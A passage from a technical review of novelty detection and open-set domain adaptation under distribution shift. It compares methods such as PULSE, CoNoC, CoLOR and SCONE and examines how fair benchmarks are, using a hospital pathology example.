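P(type j) = d · w_j · s_j / Σ_i (w_i · s_i), and P(novel) = 1 − d

A slide might have d = 0.9 and source classifier probabilities of 0.60 for type 1 and 0.40 for type 2. The weights for the two types are 0.56 and 4.94, so the final probabilities are 0.13 for type 1, 0.77 for type 2 and 0.10 for a new tumour. The most likely type changes from type 1 to type 2 because type 2 has become much more common.

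A simpler approach solves a separate positive-unlabelled problem for each known class and treats whatever is left over as novel, but the errors in the separate estimates add up. On CIFAR-100, this approach recognised 99.1% of novel images but only 22.6% of known ones, and its estimate of α was off by 0.30. PULSE recognised 63.5% of novel images and 67.2% of known ones, and its estimate was off by 0.08.

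Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text and biological measurements, and report a 10–25% gain in target accuracy over earlier open-set adaptation methods. Accuracy was 63.1% with BODA and 86.1% with PULSE on CIFAR-10, and rose from 43.4% to 62.2% on newsgroup posts. The gains over BODA were smaller on the two medical image collections, from 71.5% to 79.1% on tumour images and from 43.8% to 48.9% on skin diseases.

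These figures may somewhat understate the earlier methods' performance, since those methods ran with default settings. Garg and colleagues improved the methods' results by removing the alignment losses or varying the fixed rejection thresholds. Both findings support the case against alignment under label shift, but they also mean that part of PULSE's lead came from thresholds that did not suit the new data.

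The novel class made up between 22% and 64% of the target in the main tests. On six of the seven datasets, the estimate of this share, α, was off by 0.04 to 0.08. An error of that size is tolerable when α is 0.5, but when α is 0.05 it can be as large as the novel class itself.

Resampling by class also cannot correct a change within a class. If groups A and B both consisted of type 1 tumours, all their slides would get the same weight, and B would still look new. Garg and colleagues leave such changes in appearance to future work.

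### Limiting how much of the source a detector may flag

Constrained learning follows Wald and Saria's rule of flagging as much of the target data as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of the source data. The table shows this rule applied to the three-group example, for detectors that can flag only whole groups.

| Groups flagged | Fraction of source flagged | Fraction of target flagged | Precision |
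|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.02 | 0.05 | 100% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0% |
| B and N | 0.12 | 0.525 | 9.5% |

A domain discriminator trained on equal numbers of source and target slides flags B and N, since both are more common in the target. This classifies 70% of all slides correctly as source or target, compared with 51.5% for flagging N alone. But flagging N alone is better for finding the new tumour. Flagging B and N marks 525 of 1,000 target slides, of which only 50 show the new tumour. The constrained rule with β = 0.02 can flag only N, and all 50 target slides it flags show the new tumour.

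The result depends on what the detectors can flag. A more flexible network might pick out a fifth of group B, for instance the slides with a particular texture. That fifth makes up 2% of the source and 9.5% of the target. It meets the same limit as N and covers more of the target, so the constrained rule would flag it and find no new tumours.

The rare-event assumption is meant to exclude this case. The fifth of B grows from 2% of the source to 10% of the known target slides, so ε_shift would have to be at least 0.16, compared with 0.04 when detectors can flag only whole groups. The error bound includes the term 4ε_shift, which would then be at least 0.64, making the bound too loose to be useful.

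Wald and Saria found that applying the rule directly works badly in practice. Maximising the number of flagged target inputs means training the network to call every target input novel, including the known ones, and it overfits to these wrong labels. Their method, CoNoC, swaps the goal and the limit. For a chosen fraction a, it solves

minimise the fraction of source flagged, subject to flagging at least a fraction a of the target

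It does this for several values of a, then measures each detector on held-out data. Among the detectors that flag less than β of the source, it keeps the one that flags the most of the target. In the whole-group example, the detector for a = 0.05 flags N, which includes 2% of the source. For a = 0.10, the option that flags the least of the source is B, which includes 10% of it. Setting β just above 2% rejects B and keeps N.

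The tests of CoNoC used small models on intensive-care records and single-cell gene measurements. Each run drew the proportions of the known groups at random, and the novel class made up between 0.5% and 6% of the target. Each method's AUPRC is given as a fraction of the best result in that run. On the patient records, CoNoC averaged 0.995 and a domain discriminator 0.797. On the gene measurements, the figures were 0.999 and 0.815. These relative scores show which method did best but not how many alarms were correct. In further tests without a shift among the known classes, CoNoC did no better than the other methods.

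### CoLOR: many candidate shares in one network

CoNoC trains a separate model for every value of a, which takes a lot of compute for large networks, and it doesn't classify the known classes. CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), by Chaudhari and colleagues, detects the new class and classifies the known ones in a single network. A shared feature extractor feeds k outputs for the known classes and a set of novelty heads. Each head is a small output layer that gives a single novelty score and has its own candidate value of a.

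The training objective, written here with the constraint in Wald and Saria's form, is to minimise

average over the source of [ −log p_y(x) + Σ_a ℓ(h_a(x)) ] + Σ_a λ_a · (a − Q_a)

Its parts are:

- p_y(x), the probability that the network gives to the correct known class of a source input.
- h_a(x), the novelty score from the head for candidate a, with a positive score meaning "novel".
- ℓ(h_a(x)), a logistic loss that grows as the head scores a source input as more novel.
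- Q_a, a smooth version of the fraction of target inputs that the head flags. It replaces the yes-or-no flag with a number between 0 and 1, so that training can follow its gradient.
- λ_a, a multiplier of at least zero that sets the penalty for flagging too few target inputs.

Training alternates between adjusting the network to lower the objective and updating λ_a, which rises while the head flags less than a fraction a of the target and falls once the head flags more. The CoLOR paper's main problem statement gives this constraint as an upper limit on the flagged fraction, but its description of the method only makes sense with a lower limit.

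CoLOR chooses among its heads on held-out data, as CoNoC does among its models. Suppose three heads give these results:

| Candidate a | Source flagged | Target flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.10 | 3.0% | 10.3% |

The third head flags more of the source than β = 0.01 allows. CoLOR keeps only the second head, because it flags more of the target than the first. The developer has to choose β but doesn't need to estimate α separately.

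Chaudhari and colleagues use β = 0.01 in all their experiments, which they say is well within the range they calculated from Wald and Saria's theory. They leave a better way of choosing it to future work. Even a limit this small can allow many false alarms when a group that is rare in the source is more common in the target. Suppose the source contains no slides in group N, 10% in group B and the rest in A, and the target is as before. A flexible detector can flag all of N without flagging any source slides, and can also flag a tenth of B within the 1% limit. That adds about 48 false alarms to 50 correct flags per 1,000 target slides, so precision is about 51%.

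Training takes less computation with the shared feature extractor, because one run covers all candidates. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that sharing also improves accuracy, since features that serve both classification and novelty detection may be simpler and generalize better to new inputs. They cite theory on learning several tasks at once, but acknowledge that there is no firm explanation yet for why learning the two tasks together helps classify the known classes after a shift.

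For large datasets, CoLOR can start from a pretrained feature extractor and train only the last layers. This may also help because a detector built on fixed, general-purpose features is less able to pick out an arbitrary fifth of a known group.

### A theorem on when the constraint helps

Wald and Saria's error bound does not cover large neural networks, so Chaudhari and colleagues analyse a simple model of a network that can memorise its training data. The model has one known class, a linear detector and more input dimensions than training examples. Source inputs scatter around a point μ, known target inputs around −μ, and novel inputs around −η, where η points in a different direction from μ. The length of μ sets the size of the shift, and the length of η sets how clearly the novel class differs.

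A linear detector scores an input x by w · x. Both rules choose the shortest weight vector w that meets their conditions on the training data:

- Domain discriminator: every source input scores at most −1 and every target input at least 1.
- Constrained rule: every source input scores at most 0 and every target input at least 1.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which, with high probability, the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and the constrained rule's is above 0.9. The novel class must be small and give a weak signal compared with the shift. The shift must be large, but not so large that source and known target barely overlap.

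The discriminator fails because it can separate source from target almost entirely by the shift. Only a few training examples are novel, and it can fit those by memorising their random noise. Unseen novel inputs have different noise, so they score lower than the shifted known inputs. According to the proof, the shortest solution under the constrained rule also uses the direction η and ranks novel inputs higher.

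The theorem is much narrower than the method. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, it covers only α below about 0.2%, whereas the novel class averages between 7% and 16% of the target in CoLOR's experiments. The simplified rule has no β, candidate shares or choice among heads. Both rules also flag every target example they train on, so the result concerns only how well they rank new inputs and gives no usable threshold.

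The theorem's printed conditions also contradict each other. Together, the limits on the lengths of μ and η require η to be at least 32/n_T times as long as μ, where n_T is the number of target inputs. Another condition limits this ratio to at most 4/n, where n is the total number of source and target inputs, and 4/n is always less than 32/n_T. The theorem as printed therefore applies to no problem, and its constants would need correcting before it could show how large a shift or how small a novel class CoLOR can handle.

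## Why are adaptive and non-adaptive methods compared, and when is the comparison fair?

Comparing CoLOR or another adaptive method with a fixed detector trained at the first hospital shows how much a batch of unlabelled target slides improves detection. The second hospital can weigh that improvement against what it takes to collect the batch. If the fixed detector does nearly as well, it is the better choice, because it works from the first day and needs no retraining.

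### What the batch costs

Unlabelled slide images are often easy to obtain. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, note that hospitals accumulate them in their normal work, whereas labelling them takes expert pathologists painstaking effort.

Waiting also delays the detection of new classes. With the weekly updates that Țifrea and colleagues have in mind, a patient who comes in on Monday with a new disease gets one of the old diagnoses, and the detector can flag the image only days later. Experts examine the flagged images over the following week, and their labels go into the next round of training. A fixed detector could flag the image on Monday, if it recognises the disease as new.

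Retraining can take minutes, as with ERD, or weeks of computing if the hospital has to find out which method suits its data. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) compared ten adaptation algorithms, nine on each task, with three settings each. One training run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours on a single graphics processor, so trying all nine algorithms once with each setting would take about 160 to 400 hours.

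The hospital could also spend its effort on labelling target data. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) argue in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this might be a better use of time and money if nobody can reliably tell which adapted model is good, and that it would make adaptation unnecessary.

### Two benefits in one score

An adaptive method can beat a fixed detector because it had access to unlabelled examples of the new class, or because it adjusted to the changed appearance of the known classes. A single score combines these two effects. Researchers can separate them by testing both kinds of method with and without a shift in the known classes.

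Chaudhari and colleagues report results for all four combinations on scene photographs, with indoor scenes as the known classes and a kind of natural landscape as the novel class. The table gives AUPRC for one method of each kind, both built on the same ResNet-50 network.

| | Known classes unshifted | Known classes shifted |
|---|---|---|
| No target data (CAC) | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Target data (domain discriminator) | 1.00 | 0.54 |

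Without a shift, the discriminator leads by 0.71. That lead can't come from adjusting to a shift, so it comes from having seen the novel class and from other differences between the two methods. With a shift, the lead shrinks to 0.36. The discriminator doesn't correct for the shift, and a method that also did so would have kept more of its lead.

This reading depends on the measure. In AUROC, CAC fell from 0.88 to 0.80 and the discriminator from 1.00 to 0.91, so the discriminator's lead hardly changed. The discriminator's AUPRC fell much further because, with only 7% of the images novel, even a modest number of shifted known images near the top of the ranking lowers it.

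CAC and the discriminator also differ in how they train, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of access to target data. A cleaner test changes only that access, as Saito and Saenko did when they ran OVANet with and without its loss on target images. Another useful control would be to remove the novel class from the target batch, because any gain could then come only from adjusting to the shift.

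### Is unequal access itself unfair?

A developer of OOD detectors could reasonably complain that it is unfair to compare a method that has never seen the new tumour with one that has. Garg and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the two tasks.

The reply is that the comparison is meant to include unequal access, because a hospital that has the slides would use them. Withholding them from the adaptive method would test a situation the hospital isn't in. This seems right for a hospital choosing between two systems, but it doesn't show that the losing method has a worse novelty score. The same score might do well with features from a network adapted to the target. The argument also doesn't cover a tumour that first appears after the adaptive method is updated, because neither method has seen it.

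A comparison is fair when it gives each method everything its user would have and nothing more. Published comparisons often give methods more than that.

### Information that no user would have

Tuning on target labels is the most common way the comparison becomes unfair. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers on closed-set adaptation. Of the 35 with public code, 30 had code that chose settings by measuring accuracy on the full set of labelled target data. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free procedures, but the code for five of them used target labels.

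Deep embedded validation (DEV), one of the three procedures, estimates target error from labelled source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced DEV in 2019, says that labelled target data give an unbiased estimate of the error but that using them is controversial. Musgrave and colleagues add that anyone who has such labels should train on them.

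In novelty detection, the equivalent is tuning on known examples of the novel class. This can favour non-adaptive methods too, since the original Mahalanobis score relies on example outliers. Țifrea and colleagues ran the score once with example outliers and once with weights set from the unlabelled batch. Using the outliers raised AUROC by 0.15 on the two halves of CIFAR-10, by 0.01 on house numbers and not at all on CIFAR-100, so the size of the advantage is hard to predict.

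A method can also receive the novel-class share α, as nnPU did in the same experiments, or a rejection rate that happens to suit the benchmark. Saito and Saenko list how six methods decide which target inputs to reject:

| Method | Source of the rejection threshold |
|---|---|
| UAN | Validation |
| CMU | Validation, apparently on labelled target data |
| USFDA | Artificial examples of unknown classes |
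| ROS | A fixed rule that rejects about half of the target data |
| DANCE | The number of known classes |
| OVANet | Distances between source classes |

Even OVANet relies on target labels to some extent. Saito and Saenko chose the weight of its target loss from results on one pair of Office collections, with Amazon pictures as the source and camera photographs as the target, and kept that value for every dataset. This is a much smaller problem than tuning on each test set, and they found that the value had little effect on performance. AUROC and AUPRC remove any advantage from a well-chosen threshold, but not the effect of training settings chosen with target labels.

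Many researchers also score adaptive methods on the same target inputs that the methods trained on. According to Musgrave and colleagues, researchers usually do this because the standard datasets have no separate test set. In their experiments, scoring on the training inputs made little difference to closed-set accuracy. On Office-31, the methods that beat source-only training averaged 87.2% on training images and 85.7% on held-out images. On Office-Home, the averages were 66.7% and 66.5%.

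The effect could be larger in novelty detection, because a discriminator that has memorised its batch may score higher or lower on that batch than on new slides. The researchers need to hold back some target data, as Țifrea and colleagues did, unless the hospital only wants to search the slides it already has.

### Test conditions that favour one side

Benchmarks often make the novel class far larger than it would be in practice. Saito and Saenko's main test on Office-Home has 15 shared classes and 50 unknown ones, and half of the unlabelled data in ERD's main experiments was novel. Only adaptive methods rank inputs better when the novel share is large, so a lead in AUROC measured at α = 0.5 may disappear at α = 0.05. Chaudhari and colleagues found that all their baselines failed once the novel class made up less than 1% of the target.

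They also point out that a large novel class hardly needs a detector, because someone looking at random examples would soon find it. If half of the slides show a new tumour, a pathologist who would recognise it needs to look at only 5 random slides for a 95% chance of seeing one. The pathologist would need to look at 59 slides if 5% showed the tumour (α = 0.05), and 299 if 1% did (α = 0.01).

The choice of backbone, the network that supplies the features, can affect results more than access to target data does. In the shifted scene test, the discriminator, an adaptive method, has an AUPRC of 0.87 with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CAC, a fixed detector, has 0.79 with the same features. With features from ResNet-50, a smaller network, the discriminator has only 0.54. Comparing an adaptive method on one backbone with a fixed detector on the other could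 therefore reverse the result.

The experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues contain some mixing of this kind. One baseline, ZOC, uses CLIP even in the comparison labelled ResNet-50. The figures for ARPL without shift are identical in the ResNet-50 and CLIP results, so ARPL evidently used the same network in both. Their summary of ResNet-50 results also lists the discriminator's OSCR as 0.99 without shift and 0.68 with it, but in the detailed results 0.99 is the CLIP figure and the ResNet-50 figure is 0.86. The shift therefore lowered the discriminator's OSCR by 0.18 rather than 0.31.

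Pretraining is a further problem because a class absent from the source data may have been in the data used to train the backbone. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that nobody can construct a truly novel class for a model such as CLIP, whose training data are not public. They chose the scene photographs partly because the categories are, in their words, "completely different" from those of ImageNet, on which the ResNet-50 was pretrained. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include alp, valley, volcano, seashore and lakeside, which overlap with the mountains and water scenes used as novel classes. In their CIFAR100 experiments, they avoid the problem by training the network from scratch.

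### What happened to closed-set adaptation under fairer tests

The effect of these practices is best documented for closed-set adaptation, where several teams have rerun published methods under common rules. Sagawa and colleagues tested methods on eight datasets with realistic shifts, in more than 600 training runs. They kept the unlabelled target data separate from the test data and chose settings using labelled data from outside both the source and target domains. For tumour detection on slides, this data came from another hospital.

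Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the source data. The table gives accuracy on slides from the target hospital. Every method in the table except the first used data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, for instance their colours.

| Method | Use of unlabelled target slides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | None | 70.8% |
| Source-only | None | 82.0% |
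| DANN | Adversarial alignment of features | 68.4% |
| CORAL | Matching the means and covariances of features | 77.9% |
| FixMatch | Pseudo-labels updated in every batch | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | Pseudo-labels from a fully trained model | 86.7% |
| SwAV | Pretraining before the labelled source data | 91.4% |

The first two rows show how much a weak baseline can distort a comparison. CORAL appears to gain 7 points from target data when the baseline is trained without augmentation, but it scores 4 points below the baseline when both use augmentation. That deficit could be due to chance, because accuracy varied by about 7 points between repeated source-only runs. However, much of the apparent gain clearly comes from augmentation.

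The only other clear success was on satellite images, where Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. Training on the same images with their true labels gave 58.7%, so the images contained useful information that the methods couldn't extract without labels. Most of the methods beat source-only training on a standard photograph-to-sketch benchmark, so success on that kind of shift was a poor guide to success on the others.

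Musgrave and colleagues reran algorithms from 20 papers, first tuning all of them on target labels, which favours adaptation. On Office-Home, the best method averaged 69.8% and source-only training 62.6%, and 7 of the 29 variants did worse than source-only training. Papers from 2021 had reported leads over source-only training of up to 32.5 points on a single task, but the largest lead in the rerun was 12.7 points. Part of the reduction may come from the rerun's smaller training sets and its scoring on held-out images.

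They then replaced the target labels with label-free criteria on four of the Office-Home tasks. Average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.7% with a criterion that prefers confident and varied predictions, and to about 57% with DEV. Source-only training averaged 60.3% on the same tasks. The source-only figure comes from held-out images and the others from training images, but the two kinds of score differed little on this dataset. A user without target labels could therefore have got slightly lower accuracy by adapting than by training on source data alone.

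*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 simpler methods and 3 deep ones on images, text, tables and biomedical data, and also found a clear gap between tuning with and without target labels. Lalou and colleagues say that many papers overestimate performance because they don't validate their methods properly. Some recent studies follow the stricter rule. For example, *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting individual taste in images, uses no target validation set for any setting.

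Xiong and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops on seven medical transfers when models are chosen without target labels. Average accuracy was 90.8% when they chose the best model using target labels, 81.5% with the best existing label-free criterion, and 80.7% when they chose by performance on the source data. Their own criterion, which averages the predictions of many candidate models and picks the model that agrees with this average most often, raised accuracy to 84.5%. They give no result for a classifier trained only on the source, so their figures show how much accuracy a poor choice of model can lose, but not whether adapting helped.

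Tuning a novelty detector fairly is even harder, because the source data contain no examples of the novel class. To set CoLOR's range of candidate novel-class shares, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest temporarily treating some known classes as unknown and testing how well the method finds them at different shares. A fixed detector could be tuned in the same way, so that neither kind of method would have an advantage from tuning. The results are only a guide, because a new tumour type may resemble the known types more closely than the known types resemble each other.

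## What happens when both kinds of method are tested on the same data?

Chaudhari and colleagues tested adaptive and non-adaptive methods on the same photographs of scenes, small colour images and product reviews. For each collection, they set one class aside as novel and divided the other classes between source and target so that the two differed. They then mixed the novel class into the target without labels.

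### How the tests create shift and novelty

The known classes have the same names in the source and target data, but their composition differs. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, a class such as "shopping and dining places" contains eight randomly chosen subtypes, including bakeries and banquet halls, whose proportions differ between source and target. CIFAR100 is set up the same way, with subtypes of animals and flowers. In the Amazon reviews, the ratio of favourable reviews (above three stars) to unfavourable ones (below three) differs.

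| | SUN397 | CIFAR100 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Groups of indoor scenes | Aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes, birds | Five product categories |
| Novel class | One of three groups of natural landscapes | Babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars | The sixth product category |
| Average α | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Network | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | RoBERTa, a pretrained language model |
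| Runs | 15 | 25 | 30 |

The experiments use five runs for each novel class, each with a new random split of the data. The paper's overview of the experiments swaps the values of α for CIFAR100 and the reviews, so the table uses the values from the detailed results.

Eight of the methods learn from the unlabelled target data: CoLOR, the domain discriminator, uPU, nnPU, PULSE, BODA, SHOT and ANNA, an alignment method designed for images. CAC, ARPL and MSP use only source data. ZOC, a CLIP-based detector, uses neither source nor target data. Chaudhari and colleagues gave the discriminator, uPU and nnPU extra outputs for the known classes, so OSCR applies to them too.

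### Scene photographs

The table gives the SUN397 results with ResNet-50, first without a shift in the known classes and then with one. These numbers come from the paper's detailed results because its summary mixes in some CLIP results and repeats ARPL's no-shift results in the row for SHOT.

| Method | Uses target data | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | Yes | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
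| ANNA | Yes | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
| Domain discriminator | Yes | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.68 |
| BODA | Yes | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| uPU | Yes | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| PULSE | Yes | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| SHOT | Yes | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.22 |
| CAC | No | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
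| ARPL | No | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.60 |

CoLOR had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 runs with shift. Its lead in AUPRC over CAC, the better of the two non-adaptive methods in the table, was 0.73 with shift and 0.70 without. Like the discriminator, CoLOR had a lead even when the known classes had not shifted, so the lead probably comes mainly from training on data that includes the novel class. CoLOR's constraint preserves most of this advantage under shift, while the discriminator loses about half of it.

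CoLOR can be compared more directly with the discriminator than with CAC, because CoLOR and the discriminator use the same network, the same target data and the same extra outputs for known classes. They differ mainly in the learning rule. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained CoLOR without the outputs for known classes. Under shift, this version had an AUPRC of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the full method and 0.54 for the discriminator. Learning to classify the known classes at the same time helped, but CoLOR's constraint accounts for most of the improvement over the discriminator.

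Access to target data did not guarantee a good result. Under shift, uPU and PULSE both had a lower AUROC than CAC, and nnPU gave the same results as uPU because its correction was never triggered. uPU's error estimate assumes that the known inputs have the same distribution in source and target, so a shift makes the estimate unreliable. Its AUPRC also varied widely across runs, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

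PULSE is a different case, because it did poorly even without any shift, when its label-shift assumption holds. One possible cause is that the novel class is about as small as the usual error in PULSE's estimate of α. Poor settings could also explain the result.

The non-adaptive methods also differed from one another. In a separate test with α near 0.05, MSP had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.58 with shift and 0.58 to 0.59 without it. CAC outperformed MSP by more than the discriminator outperformed CAC.

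CAC was also the most accurate at naming the known classes after the shift, at 85%. CoLOR reached 83%, PULSE 82%, the discriminator 75%, a classifier trained only on the source 72%, and BODA 70%. CAC's higher accuracy on known classes is why it has the same OSCR as the discriminator, 0.68, although the discriminator is much better at finding new classes. A hospital that cares mostly about the known tumour types would have little reason to prefer the discriminator.

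Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a classifier more robust to the shift would also have detected new classes better. Some of their results support this. ARPL's accuracy on the known classes fell from 91% to 75% under shift, and its AUROC fell too. But ANNA and BODA, at 65% and 70%, were far less accurate on the known classes than CAC and still ranked novel images better. A method that has seen unlabelled examples of the novel class can detect it without being good at telling the known classes apart.

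AUPRC also doesn't measure how many false alarms CoLOR would raise in use. With water, ice and snow scenes as the novel class, about 6% of the target images were novel. Over the five runs, the output heads that CoLOR selected flagged 18%, 12%, 14%, 8% and 18% of the held-out target images. Even if they caught every novel image, only a third to three quarters of their flags could have been correct, depending on the run. The novel images ranked near the top (AUPRC 0.92), but the threshold was too low.

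Choosing among the heads was still essential. In one of those runs, seven of the ten heads had an AUPRC of 0.05 or 0.06, no better than chance, and the other three had 0.85 to 0.87. CoLOR's rule picked one of those three without using any target labels.

### Small images and product reviews

The advantage of target data was much smaller on CIFAR100. The table gives the results with shift for both of the remaining collections.

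| Method | Uses target data | CIFAR100 AUROC | CIFAR100 AUPRC | CIFAR100 OSCR | Reviews AUROC | Reviews AUPRC | Reviews OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | Yes | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Domain discriminator | Yes | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| uPU | Yes | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| nnPU | Yes | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
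| PULSE | Yes | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| BODA | Yes | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| ARPL | No | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| CAC | No | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

On CIFAR100, ARPL's average AUROC was within 0.01 of CoLOR's, but the two methods did better on different classes. CoLOR was much better at finding rockets (0.83 against 0.73) and streetcars (0.85 against 0.73), while ARPL was better at finding men (0.80 against 0.70), butterflies (0.73 against 0.68) and, by a small margin, babies. The known classes are animals and flowers, so the vehicles are probably easier to separate from them, and CoLOR relies on new classes being separable from known ones.

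CoLOR led more clearly in AUPRC, which depends more on the top of the ranking. A person who checked only the highest-scoring images would therefore find more images from new classes with CoLOR than with ARPL, even though ARPL ranks the whole collection almost as well.

Shift explains little of the difference between the results on SUN397 and CIFAR100. Even without shift, unlabelled examples of the novel class helped little on CIFAR100, where the AUROC was 0.80 for CoLOR, 0.77 for ARPL and 0.76 for the discriminator. Each novel class there has only 500 training images, and the network learned its features from scratch. On SUN397, the pretrained features made natural landscapes easy to separate from rooms once a method had unlabelled examples of both.

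The CIFAR100 results also show how OSCR can be misleading. BODA was barely better than chance at finding new classes, yet its OSCR was higher than CoLOR's because it classified many images from known classes correctly.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods significantly outperform non-adaptive ones overall on the image datasets. This is true of the best methods on SUN397, but half of the eight adaptive methods tested there had a lower AUROC than CAC under shift. On CIFAR100, CoLOR was the only adaptive method with a higher AUROC than ARPL. The six adaptive methods in the table have an average AUROC of 0.68 on CIFAR100, against 0.73 for the two non-adaptive ones, though their average AUPRC is slightly higher (0.20 against 0.17). ZOC, which also uses no target data, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR100 than all of them, at 0.95, but its pretraining gave it a large advantage. The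 evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an adaptive method can do much better than a fixed detector if it suits the data, but can do worse if it doesn't.

On the reviews, CoLOR, uPU and the discriminator all had a clearly higher AUPRC than the non-adaptive methods. There are no results without shift, so it is unclear how much of this advantage comes from seeing the novel category. CoLOR's AUPRC was only slightly higher than uPU's, at 0.54 against 0.51. CAC and ARPL had a higher AUROC than CoLOR for two of the six categories, industrial supplies and groceries.

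The review categories do not fully meet the separability assumption, and Chaudhari and colleagues take CoLOR's lead there as a sign that it tolerates some violation. In their synthetic test, however, CoLOR failed when the violation was large. The test uses the Gaussian model from their theorem with α = 0.15 and varies the angle between the direction of the shift and the direction that marks the novel class. CoLOR's AUROC was 0.94 at 90 degrees, 0.88 at 45 degrees, 0.69 at 22.5 degrees and 0.29, well below chance, at 11.25 degrees. The discriminator's AUROC was only 0.51 even at 90 degrees, and it did worse than CoLOR at every angle.

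### The size of the novel class

In another experiment on SUN397 with shift, Chaudhari and colleagues varied α, the novel class's share of the target data. CoLOR's lead in AUPRC was clearest when this share was below 20%. Above 30%, the other adaptive methods rapidly caught up, and below about 1% all the baselines failed. A larger novel class gives the discriminator a stronger signal relative to the shift, so the constraint matters less.

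Part of the rise in AUPRC as α grows comes from a higher chance level rather than better detection. When water, ice and snow scenes went from about 5% of the target to about 50%, MSP's AUPRC under shift rose from 0.05 to 0.55, but its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52. The gap between two methods at the same α is therefore more informative than either curve's height.

The gap narrows more for some classes than for others. In another CIFAR100 experiment with α around 0.23, the discriminator nearly matched CoLOR at finding babies (AUPRC 0.77 against 0.80) but was well behind at finding men (0.64 against 0.79).

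CoLOR also depends on its list of candidate novel-class shares, which ran from 0.02 to 0.45. When every candidate was 0.2 or higher, its AUPRC on water, ice and snow scenes fell from 0.93 to between 0.58 and 0.74. It fell much less on the other two landscape groups. Chaudhari and colleagues report that adding lower candidates makes little difference, but their results for the ranges 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1 are identical to three rows from a separate experiment on the number of candidates. This looks like a copying error, so the effect of very small candidates remains unclear.

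### Who ran the comparison

CoLOR's designers also chose the datasets, created the shifts and ran the competing methods. To limit their own advantage, they fixed CoLOR's false-alarm limit at 0.01 throughout and kept each method's settings the same across all runs on a dataset. But the tests involve the kind of shift and the small novel classes that they built CoLOR to handle, and in the image datasets they looked for novel classes that a classifier given the true labels could separate.

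A similar pattern appears in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, who designed PULSE. PULSE easily beat BODA in their tests, which had label shift and much larger novel classes, whereas BODA beat PULSE on SUN397 with shift. Both results may be correct, since the conditions differ so much. A hospital should give more weight to the test that better resembles its own data than to either overall ranking.

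### A comparison by another group

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, developed a method called SCONE and compared it with methods that use no unlabelled data. They describe the data that a classifier meets in use as a mixture of three parts:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_ordinary + π_c · P_shifted + π_s · P_novel

The ordinary part of the unlabelled data has the same distribution as the source. The shifted part contains known classes that look different. The share of novel-class images is π_s, called α elsewhere. In the main experiment, 40% of the unlabelled images are ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 50% are CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, and 10% come from a novel collection, such as house numbers. The noisy photographs fall outside the definition of background shift because the source contains no images like them.

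SCONE extends WOODS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. WOODS flags as many unlabelled images as it can while flagging at most 5% of the source images and keeping the classifier accurate on the source. This is close to CoLOR's rule, but WOODS uses the energy score, −log Σ_c exp(l_c). It flags an image when its energy is above zero, which requires every logit l_c to be negative.

WOODS limits how many source images are flagged, but that limit does not cover noisy images. Training therefore also raises the energy of noisy photographs of known classes, which flattens their class probabilities. A classifier trained only on the source labelled 75.1% of noisy images correctly. After training with WOODS on a batch with house numbers as the novel class, accuracy on noisy images was 52.8%.

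SCONE requires the clean source images to have energy below a negative margin η, not just below zero. Noisy images have features similar to those of clean images of the same class, so lowering the energy of the clean images also tends to lower the energy of the noisy ones. With η = −10, accuracy on noisy images rose to 84.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 95%.

Bai and colleagues prove a simple version for two classes. Let f be the difference between the two logits, which are f/2 and −f/2. Assume that every shifted image has a source image of the same class so close to it that f differs by less than D between them. If the energy of every source image is below

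η < −log 2 − D/2

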